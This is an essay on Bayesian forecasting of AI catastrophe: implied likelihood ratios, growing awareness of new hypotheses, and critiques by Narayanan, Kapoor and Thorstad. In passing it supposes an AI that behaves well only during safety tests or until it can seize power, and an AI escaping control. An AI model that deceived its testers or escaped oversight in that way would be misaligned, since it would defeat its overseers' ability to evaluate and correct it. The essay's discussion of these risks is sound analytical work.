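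On Lange's reading, the implied likelihood ratio is the total weight a forecaster has to claim for everything after the free move, which is the choice of prior. It doesn't matter when they learned each fact, or whether they ever held the prior. This suits AI forecasts, since people often work out their priors last. But the audience has to accept the prior, and people who disagree about AI risk seldom accept each other's.

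### Hypotheses nobody had thought of

Garber's repair covers only claims that the forecaster has already considered. Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, give the example of Columbus, who could have assigned probabilities to sinking, turning back or reaching India, but not to finding a continent he had never imagined. They call such discoveries growing awareness. Many people's first encounter with the case for AI risk was probably of this kind, because it had never occurred to them that an AI might take control of the world.

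*New theory about old evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2015) gives the example of a food inspector who orders five dishes from a restaurant and tests each one for salmonella. She assumes that each dish has a 1% chance of infection if the kitchen takes the required precautions and a 20% chance if it doesn't. All five tests are positive. The probability of that is 0.01^5, or one in 10 billion, for a careful kitchen and 0.2^5, or about one in 3,000, for a careless one. If she began with even odds, she should now favour the careless kitchen by 3.2 million to 1.

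Then she realizes that the test strips might be contaminated, which would make every test positive. Suppose she decides she should have given this a 1% chance from the start and split the rest equally between the two kinds of kitchen. Her probability for contaminated strips is now 98.4%. The odds that a careless kitchen explains the results were 3.2 million to 1 in favour and are now 63 to 1 against. Dividing the new odds by the old gives a ratio of about 1 in 200 million, although she hasn't tested another dish.

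That number isn't a likelihood ratio because the alternative to "careless kitchen" changed from "careful kitchen" alone to "careful kitchen" or bad strips. Wenmackers and Romeijn suggest adding a catch-all hypothesis, "something else", to every list. They don't give it a definite probability, since nobody can say how likely the test results are under an unspecified explanation. The inspector's early figures are then conditional on the right explanation being one of the two she had listed. A published prior for AI catastrophe may depend on a similar unstated condition.

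Karni and Vierø propose that in such cases the new possibility takes probability from all the old ones in proportion, so the old ones keep their relative odds. In the next table, an invented forecaster considers three outcomes for this century, then hears for the first time that an AI might cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals nobody intended. The forecaster gives this new outcome a probability of 20% and multiplies each of the other probabilities by 0.8.

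| Outcome | Before | After | New odds ÷ old odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advanced AI | 60% | 48% | 0.62 |
| Advanced AI without a catastrophe | 30% | 24% | 0.74 |
| Catastrophe because people misuse AI | 10% | 8% | 0.78 |
| Catastrophe because AI pursues unintended goals | Not considered | 20% | None |
| Any AI catastrophe | 10% | 28% | 3.5 |

The first three outcomes stay in the proportions 6 to 3 to 1, as the rule requires, but each has a different ratio in the last column. The probability of any AI catastrophe rises from 10% to 28%, which gives a ratio of 3.5. A reader who saw only those two percentages would look for evidence with that likelihood ratio and would not find any.

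The rule can't prevent this because it can't apply to the odds of a claim against its negation, which are the odds an implied likelihood ratio compares. Steele and Stefánsson explain why in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*. If the rule kept those odds fixed, the probability of every old claim would also stay fixed, leaving no probability for the new possibility.

The rule also doesn't fully determine the new probabilities, as Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021) note in *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence*. The 20% in the table was a free choice. With 5% instead, the total for any AI catastrophe would be 14.5%, an implied likelihood ratio of 1.5. With 50%, the total would be 55%, a ratio of 11.

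Steele and Stefánsson doubt that old possibilities should always keep their relative odds. In one of their examples, you see your partner enter your best friend's house after claiming to be working late, and you conclude that they are having an affair. Another friend suggests that they might be planning your surprise party. An affair now seems less likely relative to an innocent friendship, though you had already considered both. Similarly, someone who first hears that an AI might recognise safety tests and behave well only during them should rethink what good test results show about the possibilities they had already considered. Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, looks for a plausible restricted version of the rule that gives the right results and finds none.

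### What if both probabilities are guesses?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have a more general objection. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a forecaster has only three ways to try to convince a sceptic, and that none of them works for extinction caused by AI.

One way to estimate the risk is to count past cases. People have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes, but Narayanan and Kapoor think we can't use any of these to predict whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Another is to calculate it from a reliable theory. That is possible for asteroids, because astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts to the frequency of large ones, and physicists can estimate how large an impact would have to be to cause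 a global disaster. Nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and government.

That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.25% or less, and another quarter put it at 12% or more. Moving from 0.25% to 12% requires a likelihood ratio of about 54.

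A good forecasting record can't show which judgement to trust, because somebody who always exaggerates tiny risks can still have an excellent record. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One reports it exactly, and the other does the same but never goes below 1%. It would take around 100 million forecasts to be 95% sure of seeing that the first is better under a standard logarithmic scoring rule, and around a trillion under the Brier score, another common rule.

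Narayanan and Kapoor object to using AI risk forecasts to justify costly policies, especially restrictions on AI development. They don't object in principle to giving unique events a probability, and they accept that better evidence could make these forecasts useful one day. A commenter replies that if the risk is so uncertain, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident that restrictions are unnecessary either. They would presumably answer that anyone who wants to restrict people's freedom has to justify the probability behind the restriction. That is a reasonable principle for governments, but it doesn't show that the risk is low.

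If the stated prior and posterior odds are guesses, an implied likelihood ratio divides one guess by another, and their errors can compound. If each set of odds could be ten times too high or too low, the ratio could be wrong by a factor of 100.

A defender of the calculation can reply that it checks whether a person's statements are consistent, which doesn't require any of them to be accurate. Suppose someone says their prior was 1%, their evidence has a likelihood ratio of about 3, and their posterior is 20%. A ratio of 3 raises 1% to only 2.9%, so at least one of the three statements is wrong, whatever the true risk. The check needs a stated prior, but not a correct reference class. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves want forecasters to explain their process and evidence, and the calculation is one way to test that explanation.

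A consistent forecast can still be baseless. Narayanan and Kapoor ask what we would think if they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years. They could claim a prior of 50% and evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4, which gives 80%. Nobody should believe this forecast, but it would pass the consistency check.

The check also assumes that forecasters' stated probabilities reflect stable beliefs. If a forecaster would say 0.3% on Monday and 3% on Tuesday without learning anything in between, a tenfold mismatch may come from that variation alone. When the statements don't fit together, the arithmetic can't show which one is wrong. The forecaster might have exaggerated the posterior, understated the prior or failed to mention their best evidence.

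### Extraordinary claims and unfamiliar hypotheses

The philosopher David Thorstad often repeats the slogan that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. In Pierson and Gibert's interview *David Thorstad*, from their podcast Bio(un)ethical, he says that by "extraordinary" he just means implausible. The slogan then follows from the formula, since a claim with a lower prior needs a higher likelihood ratio to reach the same posterior.

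Toby Ord puts the total existential risk this century at 1 in 6. Thorstad is reluctant to give a number, but says his would be a couple of orders of magnitude lower, or roughly 1 in 600. The odds differ by a factor of about 120. Thorstad thinks all of this disagreement is about priors. He says that when he talks to people who worry about AI, both sides usually agree within an hour that there isn't much evidence, so neither should have moved far from its prior. If that is right, everyone's implied likelihood ratio is close to 1, and there is nothing for the calculation to test.

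He defends a low prior partly by pointing out that many species last for millions of years. He also objects to the way concern has shifted towards AI as research has made extinction from asteroids, supervolcanoes and climate change look unlikely. Suppose ten dangers each had a 1% chance of destroying humanity, for a total of about 10%, and research then ruled out nine of them. The total should fall to 1%. Only someone with a separate reason to believe the total is 10% should add the missing nine points to the last danger.

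Pierson and Gibert object that a prediction in 1750 that people would walk on the moon or eradicate smallpox would also have sounded extraordinary and been hard to support. Thorstad accepts that some implausible claims are true, but compares finding them to searching a haystack for a needle, where what matters is how likely the searcher is to recognise the needle and how likely they are to mistake hay for one. The ratio of these two probabilities is a likelihood ratio. If needles are rare, most of what the searcher picks out can still be hay, just as most of the arguments that convince people can still be wrong if few of the claims they support are true.

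*Bayesian updating in real life is mostly about understanding your hypotheses*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues instead that the likelihoods are the hard part. To judge how probable some evidence is if a hypothesis is true, a person has to "inhabit" the hypothesis, which means understanding it well enough to work out what else would be true. This is easy for a biased coin and hard for somebody else's theory of how AI will develop. A detective who can't see how anyone could have committed the murder can't yet judge how probable the clues are if the butler did it. The essay adds that people can discuss likelihood ratios without agreeing on a prior.

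The essay responds to people who think recent AI progress has counted against Eliezer Yudkowsky's predictions of disaster. A simplified example shows why it matters to understand the hypothesis being tested. Suppose today's AI systems behave well, and a sceptic counts this against the hypothesis that a future AI will seize power. If the hypothesis is that AI systems will behave well until they are strong enough to win, the sceptic has tested a different one. Good behaviour now is about as probable under the actual hypothesis as without it, so the likelihood ratio is near 1.

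But if the believer says that good behaviour is equally probable whether or not the hypothesis is true, they have to accept that bad behaviour is too. An AI that breaks its rules tomorrow then can't support the hypothesis.

Thorstad's position is closer to the essay's than it seems. He is right that understanding a hypothesis isn't evidence for it, since a detailed story can be easy to imagine and still be very unlikely. Believers can also abuse the demand for understanding by always saying that a critic hasn't understood. But saying "there isn't much evidence" requires judging how likely the evidence is under each hypothesis, and someone who has dismissed one hypothesis as crazy is in a poor position to do that. Thorstad's judgement also predates the Hugging Face breach of July 2026. Whether that incident has a likelihood ratio of 1.1 or 10 depends on how likely it was under each hypothesis,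 so the two sides can now discuss evidence as well as priors.

### A measure of how far someone moved

When a forecaster has changed their list of hypotheses, dividing their new odds by their old odds still measures how far they moved. A move from 10% to 28% is the same size as a move from 0.1% to 0.35%, since both multiply the odds by 3.5. But we can't conclude that the forecaster saw evidence 3.5 times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. We also can't conclude that such evidence would appear at most 1/3.5 of the time when the claim is false.

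Separating the causes of a change shows which part of it the ceiling applies to. Suppose the forecaster in the table, having reached 28%, hears about an AI system escaping control and goes to 50%. The whole move from 10% to 50% is a factor of 9. A reader who attributed all of it to the incident would conclude that such an incident has at most an 11% chance of happening if AI isn't going to cause a catastrophe. But the incident accounts for a factor of only 2.6, so that chance could be as high as 39%. The remaining factor of 3.5 came from the new hypothesis, and to defend that factor, the forecaster has to explain why the hypothesis deserves 20% rather than 2%.
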